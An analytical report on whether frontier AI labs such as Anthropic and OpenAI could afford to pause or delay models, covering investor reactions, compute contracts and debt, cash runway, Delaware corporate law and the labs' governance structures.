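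A late model could cost more in lost sales. According to the prospectus, model versions less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, which suggests that a lab without new models could lose business quickly. But customers may use the newest version simply because Anthropic replaces its models often, and some would stay with an older one if nothing newer were available. A lab can also produce new versions by giving an existing model more training, so it may be able to keep releasing them even if pretraining is delayed.

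Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, or about $7.7 billion every six weeks. If its next model would have increased sales by 20%, releasing it six weeks late would cost about $1.5 billion in revenue, or about 0.1% of the company's market value. If a tenth of its customers instead left permanently for a rival, the loss would be about $50 billion, based on the earlier estimate that the present business is worth about $500 billion.

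Analysts disagree about how easily customers would leave. PitchBook's June analyst note, *Anthropic* (2026), puts the half-life of a benchmark lead at six to 12 months, but argues that the difficulty of switching lasts longer. Many businesses have built Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into the systems they use to test software and comply with regulations. But Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, when a rival's model impressed customers. PitchBook wrote its note before then, so it may have overestimated customers' loyalty.

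A long pause would be much harder for investors to ignore. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* cites a PitchBook calculation that Anthropic needs between $345 billion and $450 billion of revenue in 2030 to justify its May valuation. To reach the lower figure from its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would have to grow about 50% a year. Delaying all of that growth by six weeks would reduce 2030 revenue by about 5%, while delaying it by a year would reduce revenue by a third. Even if investors did approve of the November delay, they could object strongly to a year-long pause.

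### Holding back models in 2022

Anthropic's earlier delay was longer and came at a worse time. In CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said the company held back the first Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was and did not want to start a race. He said Anthropic "arguably" could have released the first popular chatbot, ahead of OpenAI, and that waiting had "real commercial consequences".

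Delaying Claude's release did not stop Anthropic from raising money. It raised $450 million in May 2023, and Amazon agreed that September to invest up to $4 billion. Anthropic was then worth about $4 billion, whereas the press had reported a valuation of about $29 billion for OpenAI at the start of the year. Much of that gap probably came from ChatGPT's success. But nobody knows whether Claude would have been as popular if Anthropic had released it first, so the gap doesn't show how much the delay lowered Anthropic's valuation.

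OpenAI was also holding back its best model at the time. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after what it described as six months of work to make it safer. In between, Microsoft announced a new investment in the company, reportedly worth $10 billion. Microsoft was about to use GPT-4 in Bing, so it probably knew how good the model was. Meanwhile, OpenAI was selling access to weaker models and had released ChatGPT, which ran on one of them. A delay may therefore do much less harm to a lab that has other models to offer, as Anthropic does now and did not in 2022.

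Anthropic's valuation later overtook OpenAI's, so its early disadvantage was not permanent. This is some evidence against the idea that a lead in AI is decisive, at least at 2022 levels of capability. A six-month delay might be harder to recover from once models can do much of the work of building their successors.

### The government's suspension of two models

Anthropic had to withdraw its best models in June 2026. On 12 June the US government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied. It understood that the government was concerned about a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. The Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital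 Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026), and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic then restored access to Fable 5 worldwide.

Anthropic was not yet listed, but traders could bet on its future share price through a contract on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange. The contract fell 3.7% after the order, Malwa reported in *Anthropic pre-IPO shares drop 3.7% after US government orders shutdown*. At the May valuation of $965 billion, an equivalent fall would be about $36 billion. But traders held only $8.6 million of these contracts, so the price is a poor guide to what Anthropic's large investors thought. Investors also had to consider whether the government might issue another such order, which would not be a concern after a voluntary delay.

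The effect on revenue is unclear. Anthropic gave no figure for sales lost in June, though it warned in its prospectus that similar orders could cause "significant reputational harm", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses could have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's other models remained available. The suspension came at the end of the second quarter, so any lost sales would lower that quarter's revenue and make the third quarter's 45% growth look stronger.

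The suspension stopped customers from using finished models, whereas in November Anthropic postponed training a new one. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* adds that a company choosing to pause would follow a rule it had accepted in advance, whereas an official ordered the June suspension. Investors faced a different loss in each case, and in November they were also hearing about encryption and sales, so the fall in June and the rise in November do not show that investors like voluntary caution and dislike compulsory caution.

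### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has delayed other releases, but it has no daily share price that would show how investors reacted. In July 2025, Sam Altman postponed a free model, saying it needed more safety tests, and OpenAI released it less than a month later. Because the model was free, OpenAI had few direct sales to lose by waiting.

Most of Alphabet's revenue comes from advertising, so a short delay to one of Google's models would be hard to detect in its share price. Investors did react strongly to a hurried launch. In February 2023, Google rushed to answer ChatGPT with a chatbot called Bard, and an advertisement showed Bard making a factual mistake. Alphabet's shares fell nearly 8% that day, a loss of about $100 billion. Some investors may have been punishing carelessness and wanted Google to take more time, while others may have concluded that it was falling behind and wanted it to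 move faster.

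## Whether compute contracts and debt leave room to pause

Anthropic has to pay for most of its computing capacity whether or not it trains anything. Its investors may tolerate a six-week delay, but the company would still have to cover those payments from cash or sales. How long it could afford to pause depends on how much it has promised to pay, when the payments fall due, and how many customers would leave in the meantime.

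### How a compute commitment works

Many compute commitments set a minimum payment. A lab that promises to spend $10 billion over several years and uses only $7 billion worth of computing still owes the other $3 billion. Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon work this way, with some adjustments and exceptions, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

Labs accept these terms because data centres take years to build and capacity rented at short notice costs more. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter. The company blamed its operating loss mainly on this spending and on $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching staff donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

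The table gives the terms of Anthropic's four largest supply contracts. The figures for the cloud companies come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), and those for SpaceX come from Zinner.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract and does not fix it |
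| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | If Amazon seriously breaches the contract and does not fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | If Microsoft does the same, or for capacity it has not delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

Anthropic cannot leave its three cloud contracts just because it decides to train less, but it can leave its agreements with SpaceX. It first rented Nvidia chips from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported in May. Later deals raise the bill to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects to happen this month. The fixed periods end in January and March 2027, so Anthropic could be out of both agreements by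 about the end of June 2027. SpaceX can also cancel, which makes this capacity less secure.

A paused lab might rent out its spare machines. SpaceX, which trains its own model, Grok, describes in its prospectus renting some of its capacity to outside customers, including Anthropic (quoted in Willison, 2026). But if a rival rented the paused lab's machines, the pause would help that rival train. It is unclear whether Anthropic's cloud contracts allow resale. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, the company blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements it filed.

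### What Anthropic owes

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments differ by more than a factor of three, mainly because they have different dates and count different contracts.

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $265.6 billion | Fixed or guaranteed payments at 30 June 2026 |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | $417 billion of commitments, plus an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for extra capacity from 2028 |
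| $671.5 billion | Signed contracts for computing power, including optional spending up to any cap, but not data-centre leases |
| $750 billion to $800 billion | Outside estimates in late October, including chip leases |
| $895.4 billion | Purchase commitments and leases in the 2 November prospectus |
| $900.9 billion | The same, in the 10 November prospectus |

The second total comes from Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026), and the third from AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026). The October estimates come from Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) and from Mowshowitz.

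AIStockWire traced $245 billion of contracts that Anthropic signed or amended after June. The November totals also include an estimated $451.2 billion for leases that Anthropic had signed but that had not begun by 30 September. These amounts overlap, so adding both to the June figure would overstate the total.

Anthropic may never owe all of the $900.9 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reported that $213.8 billion of the earlier total came from deals that Anthropic or a supplier could end, or that would start only under certain conditions. But the total leaves out $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under deals without a fixed price.

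Anthropic's room to pause depends more on when its compute payments fall due than on their total. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion falls due in the year after 30 September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. That averages $5.9 billion a month in the first year and $9.8 billion a month over the next 39 months. Nearly all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045, averaging about $2.5 billion a month.

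Kahn reports that at the end of June, Anthropic's customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, while Anthropic had committed to fixed payments 25 times that size. Many customers can cut their usage with little or no notice. Anthropic told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. Its contracts do not require it to train new models, but it may not be able to grow that fast without doing so.

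### What OpenAI owes

In November 2025, Sam Altman said OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, a figure that included plans without binding contracts. In February 2026, the press reported that OpenAI had told investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. AIStockWire now counts $730.4 billion in signed contracts: about $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft, $138 billion with Amazon, and a combined $42.4 billion with the chip-rental company CoreWeave and the chipmaker Cerebras. OpenAI has scaled back its plans since 2025, but the three totals cover different periods and kinds of spending, so they can't be used to measure the cut.

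Nobody outside the companies knows how easily OpenAI could get out of most of these contracts. OpenAI has not published a prospectus, and the public documents do not give cancellation terms for $688 billion of the total.

OpenAI's losses have grown along with its sales. Smalera (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1*, cites a report that OpenAI had $5.7 billion in first-quarter revenue and an operating margin of about −122%, which implies a loss of $7 billion. In the third quarter, OpenAI had $10 billion in revenue and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Its unadjusted loss was about $13.6 billion, 24 times Anthropic's. Anthropic made an adjusted operating profit of $2.5 billion that quarter.

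### Funding that depends on conditions

Some of the labs' future funding depends on how fast they grow. Zinner reports that Anthropic can ask Google for up to $20 billion more by the end of 2030, but Google can defer the money if Anthropic misses targets for its revenue over the previous twelve months. That $20 billion limit may already be lower, because it falls by up to $10 billion if Google buys shares alongside the public offering. Amazon offers another $15 billion in $5 billion steps, each conditional on adding a set amount of computing capacity.

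A short training delay would probably not affect the money from either Google or Amazon. A long pause could lead Anthropic to miss Google's revenue targets, and slower data centre expansion could delay Amazon's money. But the two sources together come to at most $35 billion, which is small compared with the roughly $250 billion Anthropic already has.

OpenAI may have more at stake. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest $15 billion in it immediately and another $35 billion once OpenAI met certain conditions. According to press reports, either a stock market listing or the achievement of AGI could meet them. If those terms still apply, delaying the listing for safety reasons, as Altman suggested in September, could also delay the $35 billion, which would cover more than nine months of losses at the current rate.

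### Debt behind the data centres

Other companies have borrowed much of the money for the labs' computing capacity. A developer borrows to build a data centre or buy chips, then repays the loan from the rent a lab has promised. A lab that stopped training but kept paying rent would therefore not immediately harm the lenders.

One company exists to buy Google's AI chips, called TPUs, and lease them to Anthropic. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) puts the company's debt at about $35 billion, of which the chipmaker Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. If Anthropic stopped paying, the company would have to find another customer for the chips. If it couldn't, Broadcom would have to cover the guaranteed part and the lenders could lose the other $6 billion.

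Smaller data center developers would probably fail first. TeraWulf has a 20-year lease for a Kentucky campus and is due to deliver about 401 megawatts there in 2027 and 2028. If the rent stops, a developer that relies on one large tenant has less to fall back on than Google or Amazon, and it could fail while the lab still had plenty of cash. Some of Anthropic's leases take effect only if the landlord obtains financing or permits, according to AIStockWire. If a pause made lenders nervous, a developer might be unable to borrow, and the lease would never begin. Anthropic would then avoid the rent but lose the capacity.

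OpenAI is more likely to run short of money before its largest suppliers do. Oracle has borrowed heavily to build data centres, and AIStockWire attributes roughly $300 billion of its contracts to OpenAI. Oracle could probably survive some missed payments because it has a profitable software business, but it would struggle to find another customer of that size.

Anthropic can also put off some of its own rent. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes, a form of debt, instead of cash for chips it leases to Anthropic. Rijo reports that the notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period" under the agreement, and that the interest is added to the debt every quarter. At 9%, $1 billion of unpaid rent becomes $1.56 billion after five years. The notes would help Anthropic through a pause, but it would need higher revenue afterwards to repay them.

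### Whether a lab could run out of money

LightShed Partners, a research firm, has warned that Anthropic could become the most valuable company in the world or go bankrupt. Anthropic's bills are largely fixed, so if sales keep growing quickly, most of the extra revenue becomes profit, but if sales fall, the bills stay the same.

Judging by its accounts, Anthropic looks unlikely to go bankrupt soon. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Its adjusted operating margin was 15%, higher than the 11% reported before the full accounts came out. Sean calculates that its cash and credit, before its November share sales, covered the next year's commitments 2.1 times. Dario Amodei said last December that the company bases its plans on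 a growth forecast near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times in ten.

A stricter test is whether Anthropic could pay for its compute commitments if it stopped growing. Suppose it starts in October 2026 with $250 billion, including the November proceeds, and raises nothing more. Revenue stays at the third-quarter level of $5.7 billion a month, costs other than compute stay at $1.5 billion a month, and compute costs follow the schedule of commitments. Anthropic then loses $1.8 billion a month in the first year and $5.7 billion a month after that. By the end of 2030 it has lost $242 billion, nearly all of the $250 billion it started with, but its compute bills then fall sharply.

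So Anthropic could just about survive four years without growth. If its revenue halved immediately, it would run out of money after 35 months. For sales to cover its costs between late 2027 and 2030, revenue would need to be about twice its third-quarter level. At the end of October, revenue was already running about a fifth above that quarter's level.

OpenAI does not publish its cash balance, but if it has $80 billion, that would last 22 months at its third-quarter monthly revenue of $3.3 billion and monthly costs of $7.0 billion. If new data centres push costs to $10 billion a month before revenue grows, it would last only 12 months. LightShed's warning about bankruptcy may therefore apply more to OpenAI than to Anthropic, although OpenAI could still raise more money.

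### Which kinds of slowing the labs can afford

Suppose a lab's revenue stays level if it delays one training run, falls 2% a month if it withholds a finished model, and falls 5% a month if it stops all frontier training. These rates are guesses based on how readily customers move to better models.

The table shows how many months each lab's cash would last, based on the figures above and assuming no new funding. The second number in each cell shows how long it would last with an extra $1 billion a month from serving customers on idle machines.

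| Decision | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Delay one training run | Past 2030 / past 2030 | 22 / 30 |
| Withhold a finished model | 40 / 45 | 19 / 24 |
| Stop all frontier training | 34 / 38 | 17 / 20 |

OpenAI's figures are probably too high because they hold its costs at the third-quarter level, while Anthropic's figures include scheduled cost increases. Neither lab could safely wait until its cash was nearly gone, since suppliers and staff would start to leave well before then.

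Delaying one training run by six weeks would cost Anthropic little. Its compute commitments come to about $8.2 billion over that period. If the run would have used a fifth of that capacity, the delay would leave $1.6 billion of computing unused, less than 1% of the company's cash. Anthropic could also use the machines for safety research or other products instead of leaving them idle.

Withholding a finished model frees fewer machines than stopping a training run, because the training is already done and paid for. The lab could use the capacity set aside for the new model to serve older ones, but only if customers wanted more of them. It would also lose the sales that were supposed to recover the training cost.

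Stopping all frontier training would free the most capacity. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were about $9 billion, while Kahn estimates that serving customers cost $2.4 billion. This suggests most of the computing went to research, training and internal use. Anthropic could move customers onto the idle machines and give up short-term rentals, which cost about $1.7 billion a month in the third quarter. It could also cancel the SpaceX agreements next year. After that, it would have to find new customers for the remaining capacity while its models became outdated.

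Anthropic could afford to stop frontier training for a year. On the assumptions in the table, that would use $37 billion of its cash and leave about $212 billion. But its revenue would be 46% lower, just as its average compute bill rose by two-thirds. It would then need to nearly quadruple its revenue to cover its costs. A year-long stop is therefore a gamble on catching up afterwards, and OpenAI could attempt one only if investors were willing to keep funding its losses. (A later section covers contract terms that could reduce payments during a pause.)

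The contracts would be less of an obstacle if every leading lab paused together. Customers would have no newer model to switch to, so revenue might stay closer to flat, and Anthropic could pay its bills for years. Labs that depended on rapid growth to cover future payments would still need new funding or easier terms from their suppliers.

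## Whether company law and voting control let directors slow down

Company law usually lets directors delay a model for safety, even if the delay costs shareholders money. Courts rarely second-guess an honest business decision, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both adopted a legal form that lets directors weigh the public interest as well as profit. But directors who try to slow down may still lose their seats, their staff or their funding.

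### What directors owe shareholders

The belief has some basis. Akin Gump's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2013), a law firm's introduction to the subject, describes directors' traditional duty as maximising shareholder value. Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware companies, and a Delaware court enforced this duty in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). The founders of Craigslist, a classified-advertising site, had tried to stop eBay, a minority shareholder, from increasing its stake, saying they wanted to protect the site's public-service culture. The court cancelled the share scheme they had used, because directors of an ordinary for-profit company cannot openly put such a goal ahead of shareholder value.

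However, judges do not check whether each decision earns as much as possible. Under the business judgment rule, a Delaware court presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. A shareholder who challenges a decision must first produce evidence against one of those presumptions or show that the directors had a conflict of interest. If the shareholder can't, the court will uphold any decision with a rational business purpose, even one that lost heavily.

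A board that delayed a model could easily meet this test. It could say that a dangerous release might bring lawsuits, new regulation or lost customers, and record that it had read the test results and questioned the engineers. A board would be at risk under the Craigslist case only if it said it was giving up shareholders' money for humanity's sake and expected no benefit to the company.

Directors may face more legal risk from ignoring safety. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a shareholder's suit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The shareholder had plausibly alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. A frontier lab's directors could face a similar claim if they had no way of learning about dangers in the lab's models. But such suits are hard to win, and the business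 judgment rule would usually protect a board that read the safety reports and released the model anyway.

Courts offer little help to investors who own shares in several labs. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta shareholder argued that Meta's directors should consider the harm the company's conduct did to his other investments. The court dismissed the case because directors owe duties to shareholders only as investors in that company. An investor with equal stakes in four labs might want all of them to slow down, but could not sue one for racing the others.

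These rules cover a company acting alone. Labs that agreed to slow down together could face claims under competition law. Claims Journal's *Lawsuit* (2026) describes a case in which the plaintiffs already accuse four labs of making such an agreement.

### What a public benefit corporation adds

Delaware created the public benefit corporation in August 2013, according to *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)*, a practice note by Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo. The statute, *Public Benefit Corporations* in the Delaware Code, requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public purpose in its charter. A board can therefore say openly that it is accepting lower profits for the sake of that purpose, which removes the difficulty in the Craigslist case.

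The duty to balance is easy to satisfy. A director with no conflict of interest meets it by making an informed decision, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" of the result. Suppose a lab's board must choose between releasing a model now and testing it for six more months, which would cost shareholders $50 billion. The board could justify waiting because the tests might prevent a disaster, or releasing the model because sales pay for safety research and a less careful rival might otherwise take the lead. A court would probably uphold either decision.

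The wording of Anthropic's public purpose does little to narrow its directors' choice. Willison found that the 2021 charter committed the company to developing AI responsibly for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". Later versions changed this to humanity's long-term benefit. People who want to go faster and people who want to stop could both appeal to either phrase.

Only shareholders can enforce the balance. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to members of the public on account of the public purpose, so someone harmed by a model could not sue under it. The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. At Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion, 2% was worth $19.3 billion. Going public lowered the threshold almost ten-thousandfold, to $2 million, or about 17,000 shares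 at $118.86 each.

A small fund, or an employee with valuable shares, can now sue Anthropic's directors for being too cautious or not cautious enough. Either would probably lose, but even a weak case can take up a company's time and money. Shareholders receive a report on the company's public purpose at least every two years, but the statute does not require the company to publish it.

A company can also give up its status as a public benefit corporation. Elon Musk's xAI, then a Nevada corporation, did so in 2024. In Delaware, the board would have to propose the change and shareholders would have to approve it by majority vote, unless the charter sets a higher threshold.

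Investors might pay less for a company's stock because of the freedom this status gives directors. Axios suggested in June that the status could lead some investors to discount Anthropic's stock.

### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic divided votes from profits in its stock market listing. Anthropic describes five classes of shares in its prospectus:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
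|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

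The extra votes for Anthropic's founders were meant to help insulate them from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Anthropic told public shareholders that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote, in a passage quoted in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's main suppliers, have no ordinary votes on their Class N shares.

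The founders also bear only a small part of the cost of a delay. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million Class A shares, together about 10% of the company. If a six-week delay cost shareholders $58 billion, as in the earlier example, the founders would lose about $6 billion, four-fifths of it from shares they have pledged to give away. Many large investors dislike arrangements that let people control a company while owning little of it, because those people can usually waste other people's money. Here, the same gap between control and ownership reduces what the founders would lose by being cautious.

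Investors have accepted founder control at many technology companies. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with this structure have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. They may have done better because strong companies can demand such terms. The figures also do not show how investors treat founders who use their votes to slow a company down.

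The founders' control has limits. Unless a majority of them agree, their special share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares, which could let outside shareholders decide. The special share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the founders' company.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, as Anthropic's outside lawyers explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023). They also get advance notice of certain major actions by the board. But the prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). To stop a release, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they elected or replace them. Those directors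 would then have to outvote the others, and management would have to obey.

*Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post (loops, 2026), reported in October that one of the trust's four seats on the seven-member board was vacant. That left three directors whom the trust had elected and three others, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who could break a tie. Until the trust filled its seat, Amodei and the other two could have outvoted the trust's three directors.

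The trustees may also lack the expertise to recognise a reason to stop. In late October they were a global health executive, a national security expert, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, with one seat empty. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. It could still be useful if its members knew when to ask for outside advice and were willing to act on it.

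Under the trust's 2023 design, a large enough majority of shareholders could change its terms without the trustees' consent. The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried calls this a "kill switch" and considers it an advantage, because trustees who fear removal will not push investors too far. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes the general problem: both labs raise billions from investors who want profits, then let self-appointed people decide how much profit to give up.

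The listing changed who can use that switch. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust. Outside investors have therefore lost much of the power Fried described, and the trust depends more on the people it is supposed to check. The trust would probably support the founders if they wanted to slow down, but if they wanted to go faster than the trustees thought safe, they might be able to overrule it with the help of employees whose wealth depends on the share price.

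Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its public purpose may conflict with their returns and that its structure could make directors and managers hard to replace, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. Shareholders who bought after reading this would struggle to convince a judge that a costly delay had wronged them.

### The foundation and attorneys general at OpenAI

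The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, appoints and can remove every director of the public benefit corporation that runs OpenAI's business. A reorganisation in October 2025 ended a cap on investors' returns and left the foundation with about 26% of the shares and Microsoft with about 27%, but Microsoft cannot vote the directors out.

OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, not to oppose its reorganisation, so it made them several commitments. On safety and security, the directors of the business must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the company's rules would allow it. The committee's chair cannot sit on the board of the business, and the foundation had a year to ensure that at least two foundation directors were not on that board.

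On paper, this rule is stronger than Anthropic's because it bars OpenAI's directors from weighing lost profits against a risk to the public, which Anthropic's directors may do. But its effect depends on who decides what counts as a safety question and whether they are independent of management. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Fried points out that nearly every foundation director also sits on the company's board, and says that Altman chose the current board. He also thinks OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to relax the terms if they hurt its price in a stock market listing.

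Elon Musk's lawsuit tested whether a donor could hold OpenAI to its original purpose. Musk, a co-founder who now runs a rival lab, accused its leaders of betraying the charity by turning it into a business. On 18 May 2026, a federal jury ruled against him because he had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had kept to its mission. For now, the attorneys general are the outsiders best placed to enforce the undertakings.

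Microsoft's influence comes from contracts. When it first invested in 2019, its licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's board would decide when the company had achieved AGI. Press reports in 2024 described a later agreement that tied AGI to the ability to generate about $100 billion in profits.

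The original AGI clause contradicted the reasoning behind AGI-premised valuations, because Microsoft would have lost access to OpenAI's technology just when investors expect to profit most. It also gave Microsoft and OpenAI opposite interests in how AGI was defined, since OpenAI could free itself from obligations by declaring AGI early.

OpenAI and Microsoft removed most of this conflict in October 2025. An independent panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including models built after AGI. OpenAI still had one reason to hurry, because it would share revenue with Microsoft only until the panel confirmed AGI. In April 2026 the companies changed the terms again, so that the payments run until 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technical progress. Microsoft can now expect to profit from AGI, and OpenAI can no longer end the payments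 early by reaching it.

Google, Meta and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, have no comparable body to protect a public mission. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a narrow majority of votes at Google's parent company, Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% at Meta, and Musk controls SpaceX. SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024. These founders could slow their companies' AI work without fear of losing a shareholder vote, but outside shareholders who wanted more caution could not force them to do so.

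### Why OpenAI's board reversed itself in 2023

The clearest test of such powers came at OpenAI in November 2023, before the reorganisation. The non-profit's board then had complete legal control of the business, and OpenAI had told investors to think of their money as something like a donation.

On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, learned of the decision minutes before the public did. Over the weekend, executives and investors pressed the board to bring Altman back, but it appointed a new interim chief executive instead. Within hours, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to lead a new research group. It also offered jobs to the rest of the staff.

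Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees, including Ilya Sutskever, then threatened to follow them. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier. Late on Tuesday, the board agreed to Altman's return, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

Staff had a strong financial reason to rebel. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued the company at $86 billion, roughly three times its valuation at the start of the year. The sale was unlikely to go ahead on those terms if Altman stayed away and the company collapsed. An employee expecting $2 million from the sale could have lost most of it over a weekend.

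Staff had other reasons to sign. The board never explained to them what Altman had done, many admired him, and some felt pressure from colleagues. Senior managers feared that OpenAI would collapse. Nobody can tell how many people would have signed without the share sale, because almost everyone who had shares to sell also had these other reasons. The board also lost one of the four votes behind its decision when Sutskever changed his mind.

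Microsoft's offer probably mattered more than its shareholding. It let hundreds of people carry on the same research together, using Microsoft's computers and its licence to OpenAI's technology. Otherwise they would have had to find new employers, and some might have reconsidered leaving. Because of the offer, the board could no longer stop the work by refusing to give in, and could only decide whether OpenAI or Microsoft would own the results.

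The directors were not trying to slow down a model. An independent review by the law firm WilmerHale concluded in March 2024 that concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances did not prompt their decision. Safety was part of the background, since Altman had complained to one director, Helen Toner, about a paper she had co-written that praised Anthropic for holding back Claude. Ordering a short delay, explaining why and keeping a popular chief executive would strain staff loyalty far less than removing Altman did.

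Fried told Gioino that the directors harmed the mission they were protecting, because Altman stayed while they and several safety researchers left. He compares them with the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, whom Unilever agreed to install when it bought the ice cream company in 2000. In 2021 those directors decided not to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner, but Unilever overrode them the next year and gave the partner permanent rights. Fried and Reiter found only three companies that have ever had guardians of this kind: OpenAI, Ben & Jerry's and Anthropic. With so few cases, it is hard to separate weaknesses in the structure from mistakes by the people in charge.

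Fried also complains that guardians can "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business by adding people who must agree to a decision, though someone worried about racing might count the delay as a benefit.

### What a listed lab must disclose about a delay

Since its listing, Anthropic has had to publish quarterly and annual accounts and describe known trends that are likely to affect its results. It also must not tell favoured investors about important developments before everyone else. Nasdaq's rules require prompt disclosure of important news in most circumstances, but federal law does not make a company announce every change to its plans. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that withholding information breaks the main anti-fraud rule only if it makes something the company has said misleading.

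Whether a delay is important enough to disclose depends partly on its length. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court said the importance of an uncertain event depends on its probability and its likely effect on the company. In the earlier worked example, a six-month delay cost the owners of a $1.4 trillion lab $219 billion. A 30% chance of that delay would have an expected cost of $66 billion, or almost 5% of the lab's value, and many investors would want to know about a risk that large. The AI Futures Project's estimate of a two- to three-day setback implied a loss of at most 0.3% of the lab's value, which a court might well consider immaterial.

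The company's earlier statements also matter. If it had promised to release a model in March and learned in February that safety tests would take until June, repeating the March date would mislead investors. A lab that never gives release dates has more freedom to delay quietly.

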